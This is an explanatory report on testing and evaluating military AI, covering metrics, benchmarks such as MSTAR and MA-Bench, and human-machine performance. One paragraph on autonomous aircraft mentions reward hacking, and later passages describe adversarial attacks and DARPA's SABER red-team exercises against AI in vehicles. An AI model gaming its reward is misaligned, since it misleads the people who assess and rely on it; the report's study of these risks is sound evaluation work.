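# Testing and Evaluating AI in Defence with Common Performance Metrics and National Simulation Facilities

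## What is test and evaluation in defence, and what does AI change?

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out whether their equipment does what they need. Testing means collecting evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that behaviour against stated criteria. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance updated in January 2026, states that the aim is to "understand, improve, and assure" that systems are safe and fit for purpose.

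Defence testing methods are old by the standards of computing. The US Air Force set up its test centre in 1951, partly because too many aircraft were having accidents, according to the National Academies' study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The routines of that era suit machines whose designs engineers can specify and then leave unchanged for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits that description poorly, but armed forces now want it for finding targets in imagery, flying aircraft, drafting staff papers and helping commanders plan.

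A commander wants test and evaluation to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will do what it should, and not do what it should not, in its intended use. A good test score is only part of assurance, because someone still has to argue that the score justifies confidence in the system for that use. An assurance case sets out this argument as claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two.

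### One missile, from requirement to fielding

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, publishes its testing rules, so the American testing sequence is easy to follow. For example, an imaginary air-defence missile might be required to hit its target in 90% of shots.

That figure means little until someone says which shots. Against what sort of aircraft, at what range and height, by night as well as by day, with or without jamming? The answers mark out the operating envelope, the range of conditions that the buyer intends the system for and that the testers cover. Hit rate is a metric, a defined quantity computed from test results, and the definition takes some care. Does a near pass count if the warhead goes off and brings the aircraft down? Does a shot count at all if the target drone crashed by itself before the missile arrived? Where a requirement leaves such doubts,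 DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures* tells test planners to write down explicit formulas or scoring rules. (DOT&E is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees this kind of testing at the Pentagon.)

Next, under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), the programme manager and the testers agree a written master plan that lists the decisions ahead, such as whether to start full production. For each decision, the plan gives the measures the missile must meet by then and the firings or simulation runs that will supply the data.

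In developmental testing, which comes first, engineers from the manufacturer and the government check the missile against its technical specification. They begin with components such as the seeker and the rocket motor and end by firing whole missiles at instrumented targets. To score the results they need ground truth, the correct answer to compare each result with. For a missile, this is the actual path of missile and target, which radars and cameras on the range can record. In its guidance, DOT&E prefers continuous measures such as miss distance to counts of hits, because they usually need fewer shots and lose less information. If five missiles all miss, a count records only five failures, but if measurements show that each one passed four metres to the left, the engineers have probably found a guidance fault. A missile that fails at this stage goes back to its designers.

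A missile that passes moves on to operational testing, which checks whether a military unit can use it. The missiles come from the production line or closely match those that will, and the crew has the radar, radios and command post it would have in war. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* specifies typical soldiers rather than "hand-picked or contractor crews". An engineer who knows the seeker's weak spots will avoid them without thinking, which can hide problems that a tired soldier would run into.

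Suppose the crew fires 20 missiles and hits with 18. That is 90%, and the requirement seems safe. Now suppose all 12 daytime shots hit, but only 6 of the 8 at night. The same total then contains a night-time hit rate of 75%, which the soldiers on the night shift would like to know about. DOT&E has criticised the older habit of averaging results across the whole envelope for this reason, and asks testers to report how performance varies with conditions and threats. (How much 20 shots can prove in the first place is a statistical matter of its own.)

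Hit rate is a measure of performance, which describes how well the missile carries out its own function. A measure of effectiveness describes how much the system contributes to the result of the mission, for instance the share of air raids after which the defended airfield is still open. DOT&E's then director, Michael Gilmore, wrote in *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010), a memorandum to the heads of the service test organisations, that confusing the two was unacceptable. A missile may meet every technical threshold and still fail in the hands of a real unit whose radar finds the aircraft too late, or it may miss a threshold and still make the airfield measurably safer. The distinction is not always sharp, since DOT&E's own guidance lists probability of hit among its mission-focused measures. Much depends on the denominator. Hit rate describes the missile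 when it is calculated over missiles launched, but it gives some indication of how well the airfield is defended when it is calculated over all the aircraft the crew should have engaged.

The verdict also depends on whether a unit can keep the system running in the field. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) calls this operational suitability and separates it from operational effectiveness. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, transport, training and safety. The verdict also draws on live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. For this missile, this testing would show whether a hit destroys the aircraft.

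Officials then decide whether to buy the missile in quantity and issue it to units. The programme reaches initial operating capability when the first unit can use the missile effectively. Full operational capability often follows years later and, according to the National Academies, marks the completion of testing and development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the average expected time to initial capability at about 12 years across 79 major programmes. Testing alone does not account for most of that time. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but according to GAO, tests often reveal trouble that began with an overly optimistic plan.

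Every firing in this story was live testing, meaning a test of the physical system or its parts. Live shots are realistic but scarce. One real example is the SM-3 Block IIA, an American interceptor for ballistic missiles. Defense Daily reported DOT&E's warning that the interceptor's reliability was not known with high certainty because there had been relatively few live firings and ground tests. Simulation, which runs a model of the system and its surroundings over time, can add engagements that are too expensive or impossible to stage. Testers can also combine live testing and simulation. A real crew may sit at a simulated console (the Pentagon calls this virtual), or simulated crews may fight each other with no people involved (constructive), and testers can connect both to real equipment on a range. British documents tend to use "synthetic" for testing in simulated environments. DOT&E's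 *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible, and that testers must keep checking simulations against physical results.

### Four kinds of defence AI

"AI" covers systems with little in common from a tester's point of view. Four of them show most of the range.

An image detector takes pictures from a drone, a satellite or a gun sight and marks the objects it has learned to recognise, such as armoured vehicles. Developers train it on images that people have labelled, and testers score it on other labelled images. Of the four, its testing is closest to the missile's, because each picture has a right answer and testers can count how many the detector gets right. But the ground truth is a human label rather than a radar track, and labels can be wrong. The score is also only a measure of performance. Wallin (2025), of the Center for a New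 American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The detector with the best test score may not be the one that best helps an analyst find a missile launcher before it moves.

An autonomous aircraft or drone flies some or all of its mission without a person in continuous control. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, which means delegating a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of carrying it out. The aircraft has to observe, interpret, decide and act repeatedly as conditions change. Developers may train it by reinforcement learning, in which the software attempts a task many times and a reward score shapes its choices. There is no correct answer to check a single rudder movement against,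 so the choices can only be judged by the outcome of the sortie. The software may also find a way to earn a high reward that does not do the job in actual operations, a fault known as reward hacking. Autonomy also affects who is responsible for safety. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), taking the operator out of control shifts responsibility and risk from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

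A language model for staff work summarises reports, translates, drafts orders and answers questions. Ten good summaries of the same report can all differ, so there is often no single correct answer (ground truth) to score against. Some outputs are plainly bad, such as a summary that includes a bridge not in the report (a "hallucination"), but the quality of others is a matter of judgement. People also use these models for tasks nobody trained them for, so testers have to establish which tasks a model does reliably as well as how well it does each one. An officer reads the output and decides whether to act on it, so it is often more useful to test the officer and the model together.

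An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources, tools and actions. A command staff might ask one for three ways to get fuel across a river by dawn. The agent could search the supply records, run a route planner, find that one bridge is too weak for the trucks, look for another and draft the orders. It can take quite different steps each time it is given the same request, so a tester has to decide whether to score the final plan, the steps, or both.

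Official test procedures cover these four unevenly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI, focuses on supervised learning, the method used to train the image detector. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for them mature.

### What differs when behaviour is learned

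The Pentagon's AI guidebook describes AI programs that follow rules written by people, such as route optimisers and older expert systems, as "just software", and ordinary software testing applies to them. Machine learning, in which a model learns its procedure from a large number of examples, is harder to test.

In a conventional guidance computer, an engineer can point to the lines of code that turn the fins, but nobody wrote an AI detector's rule for recognising a tank. That rule is contained in what may be hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, most of which have no meaning individually. Reviewers therefore cannot check the design by reading it against the requirement, and must rely more on tests. Training again on the same data can also produce a different model.

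A model's behaviour also depends on which examples it learned from. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), from the same Air Force study, calls for training data that are sound, meaning that each sample is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the samples cover all the inputs the system might meet. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because there are few records of rare events and none of wars that have not happened. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use, such as when a detector trained on desert scenes in summer is used in snow. The choice of test data matters too, since a model can do well on pictures it has already seen. The Pentagon's manual therefore requires an independent test set that shares nothing with the training data and that testers keep from the developers.

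Abrupt failure is perhaps the least familiar change for people who test hardware. An aircraft's performance varies smoothly over most of its envelope, and engineers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. Conventional test plans therefore sample a few points and interpolate. If a missile hits at four kilometres and at six, testers can fairly assume that it hits at five. According to the guidebook, that assumption fails for many machine-learning techniques. A very small change in the input can flip the output, and failures may be scattered inside the envelope instead of along its edge, with no theory to predict where. Interpolating between a few test points then tends to make the system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends characterising average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case with tests in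 which each result guides the choice of the next.

When conditions in the field drift away from the training data, the usual remedy is to retrain the model, and the National Academies committee notes that each retraining produces a new version that someone has to evaluate again. The British ministry expects that some software-defined or highly automated systems may need updates in minutes and hours. Repeated evaluation at that pace is a different kind of activity from a 12-year process with a defined end. The committee concludes that processes that served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years were not designed for AI and software, "and consequently fail".

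That probably treats two problems as one. GAO finds the step-by-step approach too slow for modern weapons, with or without AI, because so much of what they do now depends on software. Retraining adds a second problem. When programmers change one function of an ordinary program, they can often show which others it affects and retest those. Retraining can change any of the model's parameters, so a fix for snow may make the detector worse in the desert, and the only way to find out is to test it there again.

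## Why are there no standard performance metrics for defence AI?

A team that retrains a detector has to score the old and new versions the same way to tell which is better, and a ministry choosing between two suppliers has to do the same with their systems. Most defence AI has no agreed scoring method, as American official bodies have been pointing out since at least 2021.

In March of that year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, published its final report. According to NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the testing used for older systems was "not sufficient" for AI, and agencies therefore lacked common metrics for judging whether a system would perform as intended. The commissioners asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, to provide these metrics and update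 them regularly.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) found that the US Air Force still tested AI by "ad hoc and bespoke" methods. The service had no standard, repeatable process, and the Pentagon had issued no formal department-wide guidance. Most of the projects reviewed followed sound commercial practice, so the problem was mainly that nobody could compare or scale up the results. The study also described a more basic difficulty. Testers did not know which requirements to test against, because a system's behaviour could keep changing as it took in new data. A metric cannot solve this, because nobody can define a good score until someone has decided what the system is for.

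Parts of this diagnosis are now out of date. The Pentagon's 2024 manual and 2025 guidebooks provide formal guidance, although they cover some kinds of AI much better than others. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review drawing mainly on documents from large Western military organisations, lists 240 distinct testing practices. That total mixes metrics with methods, templates and procedural rules, so it is better evidence of how much work is being done than of agreement on how to test. Progress on the metric itself has been slower. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) notes that the Department of Defense now follows NIST's definitions of trust and trustworthiness, but describes a trustworthiness metric for testers as something the researchers still "seek to provide".

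### How large is the gap?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, report that the number of benchmarking studies of language models grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. Only about 2% of the total concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

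Jensen and Atalan based their count on "a simple search" of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. They give no search terms, so nobody can repeat the count or check which papers qualified. A search of arXiv cannot find classified tests, contractors' private results or government reports published elsewhere, and it may miss general benchmarks that suit a military task. The count covers only language models, so it leaves out other kinds of AI, including radar recognition of vehicles, where researchers have shared a military benchmark for more than 25 years. The count could also be too high if the search picked up papers that only ran a model on somebody else's benchmark.

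The 2% share is reasonable evidence that public research has concentrated on other things, though it does little to explain why or to show what ministries do in private. It also does not prove a shortage by itself. Applied to the 2025 figure, 2% would mean roughly 160 studies, and a handful of good benchmarks might serve an army better than 160 poor ones.

### No price for a good plan

Jensen and Atalan attribute the lack of standard metrics partly to the lack of a common measure of value like money. They contrast defence with SWE-bench, a civilian benchmark in which language models fix real faults in software. Firms pay programmers for such work, so each solved problem has a price. A military staff plan can't be priced this way because its value depends on some mixture of risk to the force, risk to the mission and how well the plan fits the political aim.

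In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, for example, participants had to work out how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. That makes the software about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of its plans would have worked. A staff with a day to spare would weigh speed against unworkable plans differently from a staff with missiles on the way.

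This cause probably explains less than CSIS suggests. Missiles have no price per good outcome either, yet testers have measured miss distance for decades. Many civilian benchmarks just report the share of questions a model answers correctly. Without such a price, it is hard to decide whether to spend money on a better detector or a better planner, but testers can still compare two detectors.

### One detector, two verdicts

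Even detectors are hard to compare. Suppose a detector flags missile launchers in satellite images. It finds 95% of the real launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. It examines 100,000 objects at a military base, where 1 in 10 is a launcher, and another 100,000 in a stretch of countryside, where 1 in 1,000 is.

| | Base: 1 in 10 is a target | Countryside: 1 in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
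| Real targets | 10,000 | 100 |
| Targets found (95%) | 9,500 | 95 |
| Other objects | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms (1%) | 900 | 999 |
| All alarms | 10,400 | 1,094 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 9% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 98.6% | 99.0% |

Nothing about the detector has changed. In the countryside there are simply far more harmless objects for each launcher, and 1% of a very large number swamps 95% of a small one. Statisticians call the share of targets among all objects the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

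*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

To reach 91% in the countryside with the same detection rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless objects to about 1 in 11,000.

Whether the detector is good enough depends on how its alarms are used as well as on the base rate. A commander who meant to fire on the alarms might accept it at the base but would surely reject it in the countryside. An analyst looking for launchers in the countryside might still find it very useful, because she would have 1,094 objects to check instead of 100,000, and they would include 95 of the 100 launchers.

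Overall accuracy, in the bottom row of the table, can mislead. It is slightly higher in the countryside, even though nine in ten alarms there are wrong. A detector that never raised an alarm there would find nothing, yet its accuracy would be higher still, at 99.9%. An article on AI metrics in the IEEE's Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine (2023) makes the same point about events that occur 1% of the time, and advises evaluators to give the rare event more weight in the metric or more examples in the test data. Public claims often omit the details needed to interpret them. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of "about 80 percent" for the software that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, first sent to the Middle East. Without a definition, that figure could be a detection rate, a precision or the share of all decisions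 that were correct.

The standard remedy is to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately and let each user supply the base rate. Differing base rates therefore rule out a common pass mark for precision, but not common metrics. The remedy assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when the detector is used somewhere new.

### Terrain, sensor and enemy

Benchmark scores often do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. The best public evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks now score about 99% on its standard test. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image,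 including the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The backgrounds in the test and training images are so similar that a network can score well without using any information from the vehicle.

Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scenery. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on new images of those scenes, but 22.8% on images of factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the second score to 30.8%, so the background clues the network had learned were misleading in new scenes. Average accuracy also fell as the radar's downward angle moved further from those used in training, to 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees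 and 26% at 45 degrees. A buyer who saw only the 96.8% score would have learned very little about how the network performs in other conditions, though the exact figures do not carry over to a fielded system because these were civilian vehicles and experimental networks.

The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental targeting program in 2021. A general told Defense One, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, that the program performed well in perfect conditions but poorly after a subtle change. It was right about 25% of the time, although its own confidence rating was 90%.

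Testers could evaluate a system under each condition separately, but the number of conditions grows quickly. ATRNet-STAR includes five scenes, four sensor angles, two radar bands and four polarisations (orientations of the radar wave), which would make 160 combinations if all were tested. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds camouflage, partial concealment, image resolution and changes to the vehicle itself. Averaging the results gives a single number, but that number depends on how many images come from each combination, and setting those proportions means deciding which kind of war to prepare for.

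Enemy adaptation is a weak explanation for the lack of standard metrics for defence AI. Radar and missile engineers have always had opponents who jam and deceive, and they kept their measures. Adaptation does shorten the time a score stays valid, because a detector's 95% score from spring may no longer hold once the other side has seen it in use. The National Academies committee reported that defences against attacks on AI stopped the attacks they were built for but not new ones, and that making a model more robust often lowered its ordinary performance. It also found that this research relied on benchmark data that were inadequate for simulating real operations. Many published attacks require free access to the model, which the committee thought an enemy was unlikely to have if the usual protections were in place, but camouflage requires no access.

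### When nobody knows the right answer

All the scores so far depend on ground truth. The Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine article sorts AI applications by how much ground truth they have. Object recognition in images has clear answers, even if labelling them is slow and expensive. Some applications have clear answers but so few important cases that accuracy is misleading, as in the countryside example. Others lack a right answer but have a reasonable substitute, and some lack even that. Translation, like summarising, has no single right answer. But intelligence analysts often sort foreign documents by the names in them, and a name is either right or wrong, so testers can score the names as a proxy for the translation.

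Military planning is harder. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The models had to write a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines its problem before proposing solutions. Since no single brief is correct, experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, such as recognising a conflict between two of the commander's tasks. The best model met 62% of them. About six in ten failures were omissions, which a test that only looked for false statements would have missed.

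Four trained military planners also checked a sample of 190 of these verdicts. Their agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and they split two against two on 26 items. They were judging whether a brief met a written requirement, which should be easier than judging whether a plan is good. A metric for planning therefore reflects a good deal of disagreement among the people who set the standard, and a small difference between two models' scores may mean nothing.

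In war, even a question with a definite answer, such as whether a building is a command post, may go unanswered. US doctrine treats target vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, as optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation of strikes on Iran. A former intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If a commander does skip it, testers may never learn whether the software was right.

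Missing ground truth is a strong explanation for the lack of standard metrics for planners, translators and agents, but a weak one for detectors on a test range, where testers know where the vehicles are because they placed them.

### Secret data and separate suppliers

Shared metrics would be easier to establish if everyone could run them on the same data. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, a speaker describes how classification, incompatible equipment and proprietary data formats make it hard to bring data and tools together inside the Pentagon. Real planning documents were too sensitive to use in MA-Bench, so experts wrote fictional ones. MA-Bench also has no human score to compare with the models' 62%, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief. The whole test is published so that others can repeat it, but future models may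 train on the published documents and score better without planning better.

Secrecy hinders public comparison of AI models more than it hinders a ministry's own comparisons. The definition of a false-alarm rate is not secret, and a ministry can test several suppliers' models on data the suppliers have not seen. The Pentagon's manual already requires testers to keep test data from developers. But secrecy does prevent the kind of outside scrutiny that exposed the weakness in MSTAR, because anyone could download those images and try hiding the vehicle in them.

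When each supplier designs its own test, a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects a better system or an easier test. Jensen and Atalan complain that companies can offer little proof beyond marketing claims and demonstrations. Academic results can also vary widely, even on shared data. Researchers have devised more than 50 experimental set-ups for MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer radar dataset, and users of some other radar collections choose their own subsets of targets. Training choices matter too. On the change-of-scene test, Shaya's general-purpose network beat a specialised radar model by 22.8% to 16.8%, while the dataset's own researchers, using the same models and images, had found the radar model ahead by 19.5% to 16.5%.

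This looks like the easiest cause to remove. A buyer would have to require a common test procedure in every contract.

### Benchmarks built for other work

Armed forces could borrow civilian benchmarks, which may be good enough for routine office work but fit military tasks poorly. During the MA-Bench trials, one commercial model's content filter cut off every brief in one crisis and four out of five in another, a problem that a benchmark of medical or legal questions would not have revealed. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even existing military benchmarks tend to ignore the law of war, assume good intelligence and test large models in the cloud, although a unit in the field may have to run a small or compressed one. In its tests on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts, small models built for field hardware broke legal constraints in nearly 70% of cases.

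Defence also had no finished civilian standard to copy. *Position* (2025), a paper on using human exams to test AI, observes that machine learning has no widely adopted framework for building and validating benchmarks, whereas educational testing has had one for decades. The Decoder reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which 78% of language-model benchmarks defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were vague or disputed.

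Purpose-built military tests have begun to appear. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four commercial models the college's oral examination for senior officers, a procedure they call MilBench. All four passed, one with an average of 3.98 on the college's grade scale and the others with averages between 3.28 and 3.38. The researchers say general-purpose benchmarks had not shown this difference. The trial was small, with eight examiners, all of whom knew they were questioning a machine. The 13 to 16 grades per model came from only three panels, so the statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the lead.

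The problem in 2026 therefore differs slightly from the one CSIS described. Military benchmarks for language models exist, but their results cannot be compared directly. MilBench gives a grade from a panel, WARBENCH scores tactical decisions and legal compliance separately, and MA-Bench subtracts penalties for bad moves from credit for good ones. A model could earn a B+ from the War College and still leave out a third of what a planning staff needs, and there is no way to convert one measure into the other.

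### Why readiness levels do not fill the gap

The Pentagon rates the maturity of new technology on a common scale. Its technology readiness levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has been proven in operations. Officials can use the levels to compare a battery with a radar, which makes them appealing for AI as well.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that technology readiness levels do not suit AI. A system reaches level 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment. An AI model can do that and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, perhaps as soon as the following week in nearby terrain. The levels also do not explicitly cover data quality, how well users can see why the system gave an answer, or whether they trust it too much or too little.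 It is also unclear whether a retrained model should keep the level of the previous version.

Part of this criticism applies to any technology. Readiness levels do not measure performance, and a missile that works in one demonstration can fail in another climate. But a learned model can fail abruptly between test points, so a single demonstration shows less about how it will perform.

Browne and Bailey propose keeping stages but adding five criteria that a system must meet: alignment with the commander's intent and rules, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness. These criteria are more useful than a single level as a checklist before fielding a system, but they are unfinished as a metric. Browne and Bailey concede that judging alignment is partly a matter of values, and two assessors could honestly disagree about whether a system had passed. Justified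 confidence also requires error rates across many scenarios, so the difficulties of measuring those rates remain.

### Should the metrics be common at all?

Some of these difficulties suggest that a universal standard would be a mistake. A logistics planner, a drone and an image detector do different jobs, and the same detector can be adequate in one place and inadequate in another. The Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine article recommends deriving metrics from a detailed description of the mission. Jensen and Atalan agree that units should differ between targeting, logistics, cyber defence and intelligence work.

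The history of MSTAR also supports this side of the argument. It was the common benchmark for radar recognition for 25 years, and systems reached a score of 99% partly by recognising the grass in the images rather than the targets. When a whole field competes on one test, researchers have a stronger incentive to raise the score than to examine what it measures. A ministry that paid suppliers according to such a score could expect the same problem, at greater expense.

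But the case for mission-specific metrics only justifies different tasks and pass marks. It does not justify letting each programme define a false alarm for itself or choose whether to report the terrain. Jensen and Atalan want shared evaluation protocols alongside their context-specific units, including comparisons of people working with and without AI. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, also calls for a standardised benchmarking framework. Shaya makes the most concrete proposal, that radar researchers report three things alongside any accuracy figure: the score with the vehicle hidden, the score with the background hidden, and the gap between the sensor angles in training and in testing. A commander could not tell from these figures what score is good enough, but they would have exposed the weakness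 of MSTAR's 99% at once.

The reply works best for detectors, where testers can agree on what to count. For planning models, a common procedure could fix the documents, the time allowed and the number of graders, and require testers to publish how often the graders disagreed, but it could not make the graders agree. For the launcher detector, a common report would give the two error rates, the number of objects behind each, and the terrain and sensor angles in the test. The commander and the analyst could then reach different decisions from the same report, each for a good reason.

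## What would a common set of measures contain?

A common set of measures needs to cover the model, the whole system, the people who use it and the mission, because a good result at one of these levels can hide a bad one at the next. Two error rates and a note on the terrain describe a detector, but armed forces buy detectors as parts of larger systems, which people then use on missions.

The Pentagon already divides the work in roughly this way. In May 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released four test frameworks, which cover the AI model with its data and algorithms, its integration into larger systems, its interaction with people, and its performance in realistic operations (CDAO, 2024). CDAO called them a first step and promised guidebooks and codebooks with more technical detail. In July 2026, its public resource page, *Testing and Evaluation*, still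 listed the same four and no later edition. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also has a section on them, so they appear to be the current public version.

CDAO presents each framework as a guide to what testers should consider. Programmes choose their own metrics and use CDAO's checklist to check whether they are relevant to the task. The frameworks therefore provide a common structure but not common formulas, which have to come from statistics, engineering and psychology.

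An imaginary example shows how the formulas apply at all four levels. An air base buys an AI system that warns of hostile drones. A radar detects a flying object, a camera turns towards it, a model classifies it as a drone or a bird, and an operator decides whether to shoot.

### The model

Suppose testers show the model 1,000 video clips, 200 of hostile drones and 800 of birds and other harmless objects. The model flags 180 of the drone clips and 40 of the harmless ones.

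| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or detection rate | Drones flagged ÷ all drones | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| Precision | Drones flagged ÷ all alarms | 180 ÷ 220 = 82% |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless objects flagged ÷ all harmless objects | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.86 |
| Calibration error | Gap between expected and actual correct alarms, added up over confidence groups, ÷ all alarms | 19 ÷ 220 = 8.6% |
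| Loss under shift | Recall in the original conditions − recall in new ones | 90% − 60% = 30 points |
| Attack success rate | Drones missed only because of the attack ÷ drones found without it | 45 ÷ 180 = 25% |

Researchers like the F1 score because it combines precision and recall into one number. But it gives them equal weight, and a base commander may care more about one than the other, so it makes a poor headline figure.

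Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers measure it by grouping the alarms by confidence. Suppose the model gave 100 alarms an average confidence of 97%, and 94 were correct, three fewer than that confidence implies. It gave the other 120 an average of 85%, which implies 102 correct alarms, but only 86 were. The gaps total 19 alarms out of 220. Most of the error is in the less certain group, where an operator most needs an accurate warning. The Air Force's experimental targeting program had a gap of 65 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The result depends on how testers divide the alarms, so a common definition has to specify the groups. Testers also need to report recall and precision alongside calibration. A model that gave every alarm 82% confidence would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but its confidence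 figure would be useless for telling a good alarm from a bad one.

To measure the effect of distribution shift, testers repeat the test in fog, in snow or with another camera and report the result for each condition separately, including the worst. The 30-point loss in the table is invented, but a radar network lost 74 points when Shaya moved it from bare soil to towns and woodland.

Resistance to attack is harder to measure. The attack success rate counts only drones that the model found without interference, so that ordinary misses do not inflate it. But the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. A low rate may mean only that the people playing the enemy had little time, little equipment or no knowledge of the model.

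The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, set up a programme called SABER to measure this in the field. Its document for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), describes planned exercises in which a red team (a group that plays the enemy) will try to disrupt the AI in autonomous ground vehicles and drones. Each exercise will last at least seven days, and the first will mainly measure how well the vehicles perform undisturbed. The organisers will vary how much the red team knows about its target and record the computing power it uses. They will judge the red team's success by how far it degrades the vehicle and its human supervisor's decisions, so the measurement will cover more than the AI model.

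SABER assesses weaknesses but does not develop defences, although the red team shares what it learns with the vehicles' own team. It excludes language models, and a week on a range covers few conditions. DARPA runs the programme at the Secret level and reviews publications in advance, so outsiders may never see the numbers. SABER's method is probably more useful to a common set of measures than its numbers are. The method is to establish a baseline, state the attacker's knowledge and resources, and then measure the damage.

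### The whole system

At this level the basic measure is the end-to-end detection rate, the share of real drones that produce a correct alert on the operator's screen in time to act on it. If testers measure each stage only on the drones that got through the stage before, the rates multiply. Let the radar notice 95% of drones, the camera find 90% of those, the model recognise 90% of what the camera finds, and the network deliver 98% of the alerts in time:

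0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.75.

The complete system catches 75% of drones, although its model has 90% recall. A perfect model would raise that figure only to 84%, so the base might gain more by spending its money on the camera. The calculation will be wrong if testers use the model's recall from a laboratory test, because a camera swinging towards a fast drone produces worse pictures than a curated set of clips. Testing the complete chain avoids this problem.

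Two other measures come from ordinary engineering. Latency is the delay between the drone's appearance and the alert. Testers should report the delay that 95% of alerts stay under, because slow alerts let drones through. Availability is working time divided by working time plus repair time. A system that runs for 190 hours between failures and takes ten hours to repair is available 95% of the time. CDAO's integration framework adds interoperability, compatibility and security, which are harder to reduce to one formula.

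### The people using it

Many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's mistakes. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of a session at an international summit in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) observe that testers generally do not check whether the person does so, and often ignore cases in which a person overrules a machine that was right. In their example, an AI with 95% reliability whose errors people struggle to fix may do worse in practice than one with 90% reliability that works better with its users.

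A short formula shows how that can happen. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI gives correct advice. Let *o*, for over-reliance, be the share of wrong advice that people accept, and *u*, for under-reliance, the share of right advice that they reject. For a yes-or-no decision, the share that the person and the machine get right together is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

If the operators of the 95% system accept nine in ten of its errors and reject 3% of its correct advice, the operators and system together are right 92.7% of the time, which is worse than the system alone. If the operators of the 90% system accept four in ten of its errors and reject 1% of its correct advice, together they are right 95.1% of the time.

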